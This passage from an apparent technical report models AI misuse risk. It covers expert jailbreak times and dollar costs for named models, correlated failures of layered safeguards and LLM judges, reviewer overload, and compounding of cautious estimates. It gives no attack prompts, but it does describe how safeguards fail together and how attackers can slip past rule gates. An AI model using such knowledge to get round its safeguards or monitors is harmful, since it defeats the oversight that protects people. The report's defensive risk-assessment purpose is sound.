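In the example, a bypass that stays public for one month of the year raises the average share who persist from 18 to 23 percent, which increases the number of successes from 36 to 46. If news of the bypass also doubles the number of people who try that month, the number of successes rises to 58. The simulation omits this second effect because it assumes that a jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts.

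The surrogate of 10 added hours gives 100 successes, which leaves room for some of this. With 200 attempts spread evenly over the year, it remains conservative until a bypass is public for more than about six and a half months. It fails sooner against a gang that reuses its own work. If the gang finds a bypass in 40 hours and uses it for ten separate attacks, evasion adds only four hours to each attack, for a total of 14. At that level, 64 percent of such attackers persist, compared with 50 percent under the surrogate.

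*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the safety case, recommends that testing after release provide a continuous signal of risk, for instance through a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks. In the safety case, testers may search the internet for bypasses and buy them on black markets, so the evasion time they measure falls when a bypass becomes easy to obtain.

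### When software does the searching

The time needed to defeat a safeguard deters people because they have other things to do. If a program does 36 of the 40 hours of searching, the attacker spends only four, and 64 percent of attackers again persist. An analyst who expects automated attacks should measure the safeguard's strength in money or computing power.

This resembles the "work factor" in computer security, the effort needed to break a system when the attacker knows its design. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies the idea to language models by plotting the success of jailbreaks against the computing power spent on them, so that different types of attack can be compared at the same budget. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) instead limits the number of strategies an attacker may try and the number of turns for each, and calculates the chance of a jailbreak within those limits. In its report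 on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also plots robustness against the attacker's budget. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n.

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares the safeguards of leading AI systems by how many dollars it takes to defeat them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimates the cost of finding one with FAR.AI's automated tools. In July 2026, FAR.AI could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro this way for less than $300 each. For Grok, $58 was enough to cover every area tested, and $24 to cover cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

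The model can use prices like these instead of hours. If attackers' budgets were lognormal with a median of $500 and a log standard deviation of 1, 98 percent of attackers could afford $58, but fewer than one in 2,000 could afford $14,000. However, these prices apply to a low-effort attacker using one set of tools. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so a careful analyst would treat $14,000 as the result of one test and assume a lower price for defeating the safeguard.

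FAR.AI also expects attackers to try other models when one refuses. If another model with similar abilities costs $58 to break, strong safeguards on the first may do little to reduce the total number of attacks. They still reduce the number that the first model adds, which is what the uplift model measures. To isolate that number, the baseline should include the other models that attackers can already use.

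The amount of computing power a developer uses for testing does not measure the strength of its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 10 percent of the tasks in a cybersecurity test against the safeguards then in place, and on none after OpenAI improved them. The GPU-hours cover the whole search rather than the computing needed for the first success, and an attacker would have to start again against the improved safeguards.

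### Whether testers are faster or slower than attackers

Skill and inside information make testers faster. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, see the exact wording of the policy and watch the classifiers' labels in real time, none of which real attackers can do. AISI also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack. Using the experts' hours unchanged as the estimate for a novice who searches alone is therefore cautious.

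An effort-based surrogate may not be cautious for the public as a whole. If a bypass takes 40 hours of searching on average, a team of ten testers will find one after about four hours each, and a thousand hobbyists would need less than three minutes each. The total work is the same, but no hobbyist has to search for long, and if one publishes the bypass, everyone else can use it without searching.

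Testers may also be slower because they cannot break the law, for instance by opening accounts with stolen identities. Clymer and colleagues leave it to experts to judge how much to correct for this. They also worry that testers may get bored, and that staff who own shares in the developer may not want to delay a release. They propose hiring contractors without shares, paying bonuses for successful attacks and dropping contractors who do much worse than the rest.

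### How the time to defeat safeguards has changed

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides the clearest public evidence that safeguards have improved. It compares two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort. Even so, AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

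The improvement was uneven. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. An analyst therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model takes longer to defeat.

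In 2026, experts still needed only hours to jailbreak some of the best-known models. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. With GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks reported to it, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

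The results for GPT-6 Astra in September were better. Four private firms, also with inside access, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. But OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and added protections against them.

These results do not form a single trend, because they differ in subject area, testers' access and definition of success. Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric" and adds that attackers have improved along with the defences. The figures can still help check a surrogate. If a safeguard adds only the seven hours that AISI's experts needed in 2025, the ransomware task takes 17 hours and 56 percent of attackers persist, compared with 50 percent under the surrogate of 10 added hours. The surrogate would then slightly overstate the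 safeguard's effect against attackers as skilled as AISI's experts.

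## Putting surrogates into a model with several safeguards

A conservative failure probability for one safeguard doesn't make the whole model conservative. The total risk also depends on how often the safeguards fail together and whether one changes how well another works.

### When a cautious value gives a cautious total

Take a safeguard that fails with probability p. Let R(1) be the risk if it always fails and R(0) the risk if it never does. As long as nothing else in the model depends on p, the risk is a weighted average:

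R(p) = p × R(1) + (1 − p) × R(0).

Entering a surrogate s in place of p changes the result by

R(s) − R(p) = (s − p) × (R(1) − R(0)).

In the ransomware example, R(1) is 20 successes a year and R(0) is zero, so entering 0.5 for account review when the true value is 0.2 makes the total too high by 0.3 × 20 = 6 successes a year.

For the surrogate to be conservative, s must be at least as high as p, and the model must meet two conditions. First, the calculated risk must rise whenever the safeguard gets worse, so that R(1) is higher than R(0). Second, the other parts of the model must stay the same when the safeguard changes. Otherwise, R(1) and R(0) would shift along with p.

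Even a surrogate that meets the condition corrects only its own input. Suppose the analyst believes the classifier misses one attempt in ten, but it actually misses three in ten. The true total is then 200 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 12 successes, while the model, with its surrogate of 0.5 for account review, gives 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10.

Risk may not always rise when a safeguard gets worse, because some safeguards may do harm. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a safeguard that runs several altered copies of a request and returns an answer typical of the majority. On 100 attack prompts, the Llama-2 chat model gave harmful output 53 times with this safeguard and 42 times without it. The difference could be chance, and the same safeguard helped on another model. If the effect is real, giving the safeguard zero credit would understate the risk from Llama-2, because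 the model is safer without it.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose three filters screen every request and each misses 10 percent of attacks. The chance that all three miss the same attack depends on how many of their failures share a cause.

| Failures with a shared cause | Calculation | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1³ | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ | 1.1% |
| All | 0.1 | 10% |

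In the middle row, each filter's 10 percent consists of 1 percent from a cause that defeats all three at once and 9 percent from causes of its own. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. (It has nothing to do with the β of a fragility curve.) Writing it as c, the chance that k similar safeguards all fail is approximately

c × p + ((1 − c) × p)ᵏ.

The first term doesn't shrink as k grows. With c at one tenth, adding a fourth filter lowers the joint failure probability only from 1.07 to 1.01 percent, whereas a fourth independent filter would cut it tenfold. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. With a beta factor of one tenth, they all fail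 together about one time in a hundred.

A surrogate for one filter can't be relied on to cover failures that share a cause. Suppose the third filter is unmeasured and the analyst gives it zero credit but treats the other two as independent. The model gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the true figure is 1.1 percent, and if a fifth do, it is 2.1 percent. The estimate is too low in both cases, even though zero credit is the most pessimistic assumption possible for the third filter.

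When test results include a correlation, the analyst can use it directly. For two safeguards with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the probability that both fail on the same input as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With ρ at zero, this is the ordinary AND calculation.

### What AI safeguards share

Many AI safeguards are language models, often from the same developer and trained on similar data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on software that AI systems write, defend and test, describes the result as shared blind spots. It cites an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, but the versions had many failures in common. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so a beta factor measured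 on this year's safeguards may be too low for next year's.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, the results were:

| Gates | Missed separately | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
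|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor formula, the two judges' joint miss rate corresponds to a shared fraction of about 46 percent. Adding a third judge from the same vendor reduced the joint misses only from 29 to 26. That judge missed 17 percent of the actions on its own, so independent errors would have left only about five joint misses. The misses of judges from different vendors overlapped about as much.

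Rules and judges are a better pair because they fail for different reasons, but Yang did not establish that they are independent. On a set of risky commands from another team, where every gate missed most cases, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between independence and complete dependence. Yang's tests also did not include an attacker who adapts. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so that only the judge can stop it.

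Differently built safeguards can also fail together because some attacks are harder to stop. In Yang's data, the difficulty of the case explained 32 to 62 percent of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty explained 71 percent of the correlation between most pairs of safeguards on one model and 34 percent on another. Choosing safeguards with different designs does not reduce the joint failures caused by difficulty.

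Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by the methods developers use to train models to behave safely. They compared seven techniques against seven general ways such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical and yields no beta factor, but it can help an analyst list possible common causes.

These correlations affect which surrogates are cautious. A surrogate of 0.5 for account review can be too low even if account review would miss only 0.2 of all attackers, including those the classifier stops. Suppose account review is also a language model, and its failures correlate with the classifier's at 0.34, the median for Yang's pairs of judges. The two then fail together with probability 0.02 + 0.34 × 0.12 = 0.061, so account review misses 61 percent of the attackers who get past the classifier. The risk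 model with a surrogate of 0.5 gives 10 successes a year, while the true number is 12.

### One surrogate for a group or one for each safeguard

An analyst can assign a single surrogate failure rate of 0.3 to a group of three unmeasured filters. This is about eleven times the product of three separate surrogates of 0.3, but it is conservative even if the filters always fail together, provided at least one of them actually fails no more than 30 percent of the time. An attack succeeds only if all three filters fail, so the group can't fail more often than its most reliable filter. Separate surrogates are better only if the analyst can estimate the dependence between the filters or has good reason to think it is small.

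This reasoning applies to an AND combination, but dependence has the opposite effect in an OR combination. The table uses failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Layout | Independent | Completely dependent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both must fail | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1, the smaller of the two |
| OR: either failure is enough | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.3, the sum of the two |

Assuming that safeguards fail together is therefore cautious for AND but optimistic for OR. An analyst who knows nothing about how the failures depend on each other can use the last column.

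Nuclear engineers have long used simple rules to decide whether components fail together. *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues, 2017) reports that analysts assume identical components side by side all fail in the same earthquake, and different or distant components fail independently. The first assumption is sometimes conservative, while the second sometimes understates the risk.

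Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, examined a related shortcut, the "weakest-link" representation, which gives a whole group the fragility curve of its weakest member. This understates the risk when any one failure disables the group, even though it sounds pessimistic. It did so for Salmon and Whittaker's component with two ways to fail.

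Korlapati and colleagues tested the weakest-link method on two groups of equipment from a nuclear plant. In the supports of a steam generator, the two controlling components had median capacities of 1.35 g and 1.36 g, so the method gives the group a capacity of 1.35 g. Allowing for partial dependence lowered the group's median to 1.23 g. For two electrical control centres on different floors, it lowered the median from 1.22 g to 1.13 g. In a separate series of calculations, they raised one component's capacity from 1.15 to 2 times the other's, and the error shrank as the gap widened, so the method is least accurate when the components are about equally strong.

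The same happens with AI safeguards on alternative routes. Suppose an attacker tries both the chat window and the programming interface, and each independently lets the attacker through with probability 0.1. The chance of success is then 0.19, but a single weakest-link surrogate gives 0.1, about half the true value. If the second route's probability is only 0.01, the true value is 0.109 and the surrogate is close to it. Protecting every route equally well is otherwise sensible, but a developer who does so should therefore not represent all the routes with one value.

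### Safeguards as nodes in a Bayesian network

An analyst who knows what the safeguards have in common can put the shared cause into the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks. Each variable, including each safeguard or other defence, is a node with a set of possible states, and arrows run from a variable to those it influences. Every node has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

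A network with three nodes is small enough to calculate by hand. Attacker skill points to both the classifier and account review. One attacker in ten is skilled. Each safeguard misses 55 percent of skilled attackers and 5 percent of the rest, which makes 10 percent overall. Among attackers of equal skill, the two fail independently. The chance that both miss is

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325.

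Multiplying the overall miss rates of the classifier and account review would give 0.01, less than a third of the network's 0.0325. The network also updates its probabilities with new evidence. If an attacker gets past the classifier, the chance that they are skilled rises from 10 to 55 percent, and the chance that account review misses them rises from 10 to 32.5 percent.

Now suppose account review has not been measured. Entering a surrogate of 0.3 in both rows of its table gives a joint failure probability of 0.03, which is slightly too low even though 0.3 is three times the true overall miss rate. Entering 1 for skilled attackers and 0.3 for the others gives 0.0685, which is conservative. A surrogate in a network needs a value for each row, and the rows for the strongest attackers matter most.

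To give account review zero credit, the analyst should write 1 in both rows rather than enter its failure as an observation. An observed failure would be evidence that the attacker is skilled, so the network would raise the classifier's miss rate from 10 to 32.5 percent.

An analyst can enter expert opinion in the tables with a weight, as if it came from a certain number of trials. A surrogate of 0.3 with the weight of ten trials counts as three misses in ten. If 20 real trials then produce two misses, the updated value is 5/30, or 0.17. This method is convenient, but the updated value mixes a deliberately high number with a measurement, so the analyst has to check again whether that value is conservative.

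Networks also need a lot of input. A node with five two-state parents has a table of 32 rows, and one with ten has 1,024. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues note that the number of possible pairwise correlations grows from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten, and that modelling them can introduce more uncertainty than it removes. They see this as an argument for small models. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show reviewers tuning a filter while the filter's alerts determine their workload.

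### When one safeguard changes another

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that the second part of the condition, that the other parts stay the same, often fails. They attacked six safeguards on the same chat model, first one at a time and then all together. Multiplying the separate failure rates suggests that about 14 percent of harmful tasks would get through the combination. Counting the tasks on which every safeguard had failed separately, which accounts for overlap in their failures, gives 47 percent. The measured rate was 57 percent. On a second model, the same count gave an estimate of 1.3 percent, and the measured rate was 6.3 percent.

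One reason is that some safeguards alter the request or the model's instructions, so the next safeguard receives different input than it did when tested alone. The effect also appeared on harmless requests. With a seventh safeguard added, the combined system refused 23 out of 100 that no single safeguard had refused. The separate failure probabilities may all have been correct for the safeguards in isolation, but they did not apply once the safeguards were combined.

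Human reviewers are especially affected by what the other safeguards do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when AI agents produce more work than people can check. Repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can happen long before any visible failure.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated such a reviewer. The reviewer catches everything up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of missing a dangerous case rises by 2 percentage points with each further case, to a maximum of 80 percent. With a capacity of 25 cases, sending all 125 test cases to the reviewer let through 57 percent of the dangerous ones, while sending 64 percent of the cases let through 42 percent. These percentages are illustrative, because Turan assumed this pattern of decline rather than measuring it in people, and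 a real reviewer also makes mistakes when fresh.

The same curve shows how giving one safeguard zero credit can make another look more effective than it is. Suppose the reviewers in the ransomware example can handle 25 cases a day. Each day they receive 30 suspicious accounts from other sources and 70 alerts from the classifier, nearly all of which are false alarms. The cases arrive in random order, and the attackers who get past the classifier are among the 30 accounts.

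| What the model includes | Cases a day | Classifier misses | Reviewers miss | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier and no alerts | 30 | 100% | 1% | 2 |
| Classifier and its alerts (true case) | 100 | 10% | 44% | 9 |
| No credit for the classifier, but its alerts remain | 100 | 100% | 44% | 89 |

An analyst who leaves out the classifier to be cautious also leaves out its 70 alerts. The reviewers then seem to have plenty of time, and the model gives 2 successes a year when the true number is 9. The third row is conservative because it removes the classifier's benefit but keeps the burden it places on the other safeguards. Its estimate is also ten times too high, so the analyst may prefer to measure the classifier.

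The opposite mistake is to credit the classifier with stopping everything it passes to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4 percent of dangerous actions if escalation to a human counted as a catch, and 9.8 percent if it did not. An analyst who uses the lower figure assumes that the human never makes a mistake. The analyst should count an escalated attack as stopped only if a reviewer with the actual workload would stop it. If the developer tests account review by planting accounts, it should do so while the classifier is running. With the classifier off, reviewers would have 70 fewer cases a day and would do better than in normal service.

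## Checking whether surrogates inflate the total risk

A risk model multiplies surrogates together, so several moderately cautious ones can produce a total far above any plausible value. The analyst should calculate the size of this effect before anyone acts on the total.

### How cautious values multiply

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) give the simplest case in *The Perils of Prudence*. If a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors and the analyst enters twice the expected value for each, the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk.

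Analysts often choose an upper percentile instead, such as a value they are 95 percent sure the factor doesn't exceed. Multiplying several such values gives a result above the 95th percentile of the factors' product, because independent factors are unlikely to all be high together. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows this for lognormal factors, whose logarithms follow a normal curve.

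Suppose there are n independent factors with the same log standard deviation, σ. Five percent of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so each factor's 95th percentile is its median times e^(1.645σ). If M is the product of the medians, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives

M × e^(1.645nσ).

The true 95th percentile of the product is lower. The variances of independent logarithms add, so the product has a log standard deviation of σ√n, not nσ, and its 95th percentile is

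M × e^(1.645σ√n).

The analyst's figure is therefore 1.645√n standard deviations above the median of the product. With three factors, that is 2.85 standard deviations, or about the 99.8th percentile. Dividing the first expression by the second shows how many times too high the figure is:

e^(1.645σ(n − √n)).

| Factors | Percentile reached | Times the true 95th percentile, σ = 0.5 | Times the true 95th percentile, σ = 1 |
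|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 10 | 94 |

The percentile depends only on the number of factors, but the ratio also depends on how uncertain they are.

If five equally uncertain lognormal factors are each assigned a value with a 5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that their product is too low is about 1 in 8,500. Some critics of cautious estimates have exaggerated the effect by calculating this chance as 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, points out that this calculation includes only the cases in which all five values are too low, whereas one severe underestimate can outweigh four overestimates.

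Compounding is much weaker when one factor dominates the uncertainty. If one of three factors has a log standard deviation of 1 and the others have 0.1, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives the 97.5th percentile of the product, which is only 1.4 times the true 95th percentile.

Dependence between the factors can also reduce the inflation. If three factors with σ = 1 have logarithms that correlate at 0.5, the product of their 95th percentiles is 2.5 times the 95th percentile of the total risk, compared with eight times if they are independent. If the factors always rise and fall together, the two are equal.

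A lognormal distribution is unsuitable for very uncertain safeguards because it can extend above 1, and a failure probability can't. For example, an account review with a median miss rate of 0.2 and a log standard deviation of 1 would have a 95th percentile of 1.04.

Adding cautious values inflates the total risk less than multiplying them does. If each route's risk is lognormal with σ = 1 and an analyst adds up the 95th percentiles, the sum is 3.1 times the expected total however many routes there are, although a true total that high becomes less likely as routes are added. *Plausible Upper Bounds* (Cogliano, 1997) found the same pattern in four case studies of cancer risk, where sums of upper bounds became increasingly improbable but not misleading. In an AI risk model, most of the inflation is therefore likely to come from multiplying several surrogates along one route.

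### Four checks on a total

The quickest check is to calculate the surrogate's share of the total. In the earlier example with two separate routes, the surrogate for account review contributes 50 of the 60 calculated successes, or 83 percent. One assumed number therefore largely determines the result, as happened in seven of the earthquake studies of the 1990s.

The share is uninformative when an attacker must get past every safeguard in turn. In the original ransomware example, every successful attacker gets past account review, so account review's share is 100 percent whether the analyst enters 0.5 or 0.01 for it.

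The next check works for both layouts. The analyst reruns the model with a best estimate for the surrogate and then with an optimistic value. For the two separate routes, suppose these are 0.2 and 0.05:

| Miss rate of account review | Successes a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5, the surrogate | 60 |
| 0.2, best estimate | 30 |
| 0.05, optimistic | 15 |

The total is twice what it would be with the best estimate. The rerun shows how much of the total depends on the analyst's caution, but it doesn't show that 30 is the right answer, because nobody has measured the 0.2 either.

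A model with several surrogates needs a rerun for each one, with only that surrogate replaced by its best estimate, and another with all of them replaced together. If three safeguards in a row each have a surrogate failure probability of 0.5 and a best estimate of 0.2, replacing one surrogate lowers the total risk by 60 percent, but replacing all three lowers it by 94 percent.

A third check is to replace the single values with probability distributions. Suppose the analyst is unsure of all three numbers in the ransomware example and models them as independent lognormal variables with medians of 200 attempts, 0.1 and 0.2, each with a log standard deviation of 0.5.

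| Calculation | Successes a year |
|---|---|
| All three at their medians | 4 |
| Mean of the full distribution | 5.8 |
| Only account review at its 95th percentile, the others at their medians | 9 |
| 95th percentile of the full distribution | 17 |
| All three at their own 95th percentiles | 47 |

Using cautious values for all three inputs greatly overestimates the risk, but using a cautious value for only one doesn't give a 95 percent upper bound. The 9 successes in the third row are only at the 83rd percentile, because the number of attempts and the classifier's miss rate could also be higher than their medians.

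Finkel describes a case in which this check reversed the conclusion of a simpler one. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of almost nine. The new estimate came from a model with 46 biological parameters, each set to its best estimate, and it made the original look much too cautious. Two government scientists then ran the model 1,000 times, drawing each parameter from a plausible range. The 95th percentile of their results was higher than the EPA's original estimate, which was therefore less cautious than a 95 percent upper bound.

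For an unmeasured safeguard, the distributions come from the same experts who supply the surrogate. Sezen, Aldemir and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Detailed and Surrogate Models*, call the extent of conservatism in current earthquake studies "essentially unverifiable" because those studies depend on expert judgement. They propose a benchmark of best estimates with explicit uncertainty, computed from fast approximations of detailed simulations. An AI developer has no detailed simulation of its attackers to approximate, so its benchmark would be weaker.

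Simulation can also make a total look inflated when it isn't. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warns that drawing random values for each input can give overly optimistic results if the analyst doesn't know how the inputs correlate. In the ransomware example, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms raises the 95th percentile from 17 to 30 successes. Complete dependence raises it to 47, so the total that seemed inflated would be correct.

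An analyst who doesn't know how the three inputs depend on each other can enter the 98.3rd percentile of each. The chance that at least one of these values is too low is then at most 5 percent. The resulting bound of 97 successes is safe but very loose.

Finally, the analyst should report the ratio of the cautious total to the simulated one. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) uses two measures. The first is the result from inputs set at a given percentile, divided by the same percentile of the simulated distribution. The second is the percentile of that distribution at which the cautious result falls. In the ransomware example, the ratio is 47/17 = 2.8 and the cautious result falls at the 99.8th percentile. Cullen applied both measures to five published simulations and to simple products, and found dramatic compounding in some cases and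 much less in others, so an analyst can't assume a standard correction.

The ratio to the mean is also useful, because expected annual harm depends on the mean. Here that ratio is 8. When only the estimate for account review is cautious, the total is 1.6 times the mean but about half the 95th percentile. Readers who see only one of these ratios could conclude that the model is inflated or that it isn't cautious enough, depending on which one they see.

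### The dispute in environmental regulation

Regulators of toxic chemicals argued about how cautious assumptions compound long before AI developers had risk models. Nichols and Zeckhauser described how the EPA estimated cancer risks in the 1980s. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and its estimates of maximum individual risk assumed that someone spent their whole life at the most polluted spot. It counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones. It converted doses from mice to humans by surface area rather than weight, which raised the estimate about 13-fold. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts who considered just two options for each of three factors got results that differed by a factor of 35,000, and the EPA's standard procedure would choose the cautious option for each factor.

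They objected mainly that the caution was uneven. Suppose that chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but the estimate for A is twice the true value and the estimate for B is ten times the true value. B then appears to be two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator will control B more strictly even though A is more dangerous.

Nichols and Zeckhauser saw this danger in a 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol, which critics said might increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers whose exposure was more than 1,000 times the level in ordinary air. The lead estimate for adults counted only harm to white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. Lead still looked far worse than benzene, so the mismatch did no damage, which Nichols and Zeckhauser attributed to luck.

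They wanted scientists to report the range of estimates with the probability of each, and policymakers to use the mean. If a risk has a 90 percent chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of being 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 2 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000 and almost twice the most likely one.

*Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter to the magazine that published the article, disputed their account of current practice, saying that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had relied on best estimates rather than upper bounds.

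Finkel's 1989 article answered a wider group of critics. He agreed that uneven caution was a real problem, since one estimate might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and another a 1 in 10 chance, with nothing to tell the regulator which was which. But he disputed that the standard estimates were as conservative as the critics said:

- Some supposedly cautious assumptions were not cautious. For vinyl chloride, extrapolating in a straight line from high doses gave a potency nine times lower than using the low-dose data.
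- A best estimate can be well below the mean when the uncertainty is wide. If three factors are each uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, the mean of the product is about four times its 95th percentile.
- The available evidence did not show a general exaggeration. For 23 substances with usable human data, potency estimates from animals agreed with those from people on average, with errors in both directions.

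The last comparison is the strongest evidence, although it left out chemicals that cause cancer in rodents but have no known effect on people. The point about the mean depends on how wide the uncertainty is. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, as in the ransomware example, the mean is only a third of the 95th percentile. Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, a shorter version of the article, uses radon in Pennsylvania homes as its example. The average level in a sample of 5,000 was about 10 picocuries per litre, and only about one home in five exceeded it.

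Finkel also objected to averaging rival theories, because a chemical either has a safe threshold or it doesn't, and an average of the two predictions describes neither case. He added that errors in ranking risks would persist even if every estimate were a central one. This weakens the argument that using expected values would correct misplaced priorities, but not the complaint that unequal caution makes ranking errors worse.

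Later calculations supported part of the critics' case. The EPA aimed to clean up contaminated sites so that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people who might be exposed would face a risk above the target. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, concluded that the EPA's instructions for calculating the risk compounded cautious assumptions and so required far more protection than that goal called for.

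An appendix to a National Academies report noted that the two sides disagreed about both whether risk assessment was too conservative and how conservative it should be. The second question is about values. According to Finkel, choosing the 95th percentile amounts to judging an underestimate 19 times as bad as an overestimate. Both he and his opponents wanted decision-makers to see the probabilities behind a cautious number, so neither side would be satisfied with an AI developer that publishes only a total built from surrogates.

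### The dispute over nuclear fire studies

Nuclear engineers have had a similar argument about fire risk. Since 2004, US plants have been able to base their fire protection on a risk study, and most that did so used joint guidance from the NRC and EPRI. The NRC acknowledges that the method was not tested as a whole before plants began using it for this purpose, so nobody had seen how its separate assumptions combined.

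The totals were high in *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, where Siu, Coyne and colleagues report that fire accounted for about 70 percent of the calculated core damage frequency at 20 reactors, with an average of 40 cases per million reactor-years.

In the most detailed rerun, described in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, industry consultants Saunders and Burns (2014) changed ten assumptions in studies of three plants, first one at a time and then in groups.

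| Assumption changed | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often fires start | −21% | −25% | −21% |
| How electrical cabinets differ by type | −65% | −8% | −12% |
| Whether fires keep growing despite firefighting | −64% | −1% | −4% |
| How much heat burning cabinets release | −69% | −72% | −34% |

Changing all ten together lowered the total by up to about a factor of ten. If the separate reductions at Plant 1 were independent, they would combine to more than a hundredfold. They must therefore overlap, probably because several concern the same cabinet fires. Adding or multiplying the results of separate reruns would have badly overstated the inflation. Changing all ten also raised one fire scenario's share of the total at one plant from 5 to 40 percent.

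Their lowest estimate is an optimistic case because it relies on some methods that still lacked supporting tests, and the NRC declined to endorse the cabinet method, which the consultants' own firm had developed. Siu and colleagues, who worked for the NRC, add that the argument about how often fires start relied on a downward trend that later analysis disproved. At least one of the ten corrections therefore removed caution that may have been justified.

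Siu and colleagues compared the models with operating experience. Three recent models predicted between 0.06 and 0.30 fire-related shutdowns per reactor per year, while the actual rate was about 0.03. The models also predicted that fires would cut off outside power 8 to 15 times per thousand reactor-years, while the actual rate was about 2. However, analysts mainly refine the scenarios that could lead to core damage, so overestimating minor events doesn't necessarily mean that the core damage figure is too high.

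No fire has caused core damage at a US plant, so Siu and colleagues estimated the frequency of core damage from fire using near misses. The result depended heavily on one near miss, the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The estimate was somewhat higher than the models' figure with that fire in the data, and much lower without it. Siu and colleagues considered the comparison without Browns Ferry more realistic because plants had since improved. They judged that the fire studies were probably conservative, but could not say by how much.

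One assumption can account for most of the inflation. *Fire PRA requantification studies* recalculated the core damage frequency from a 1989 study of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and got a figure a hundred times lower, mainly because of a finding about what a cabinet fire in one type of room could damage.

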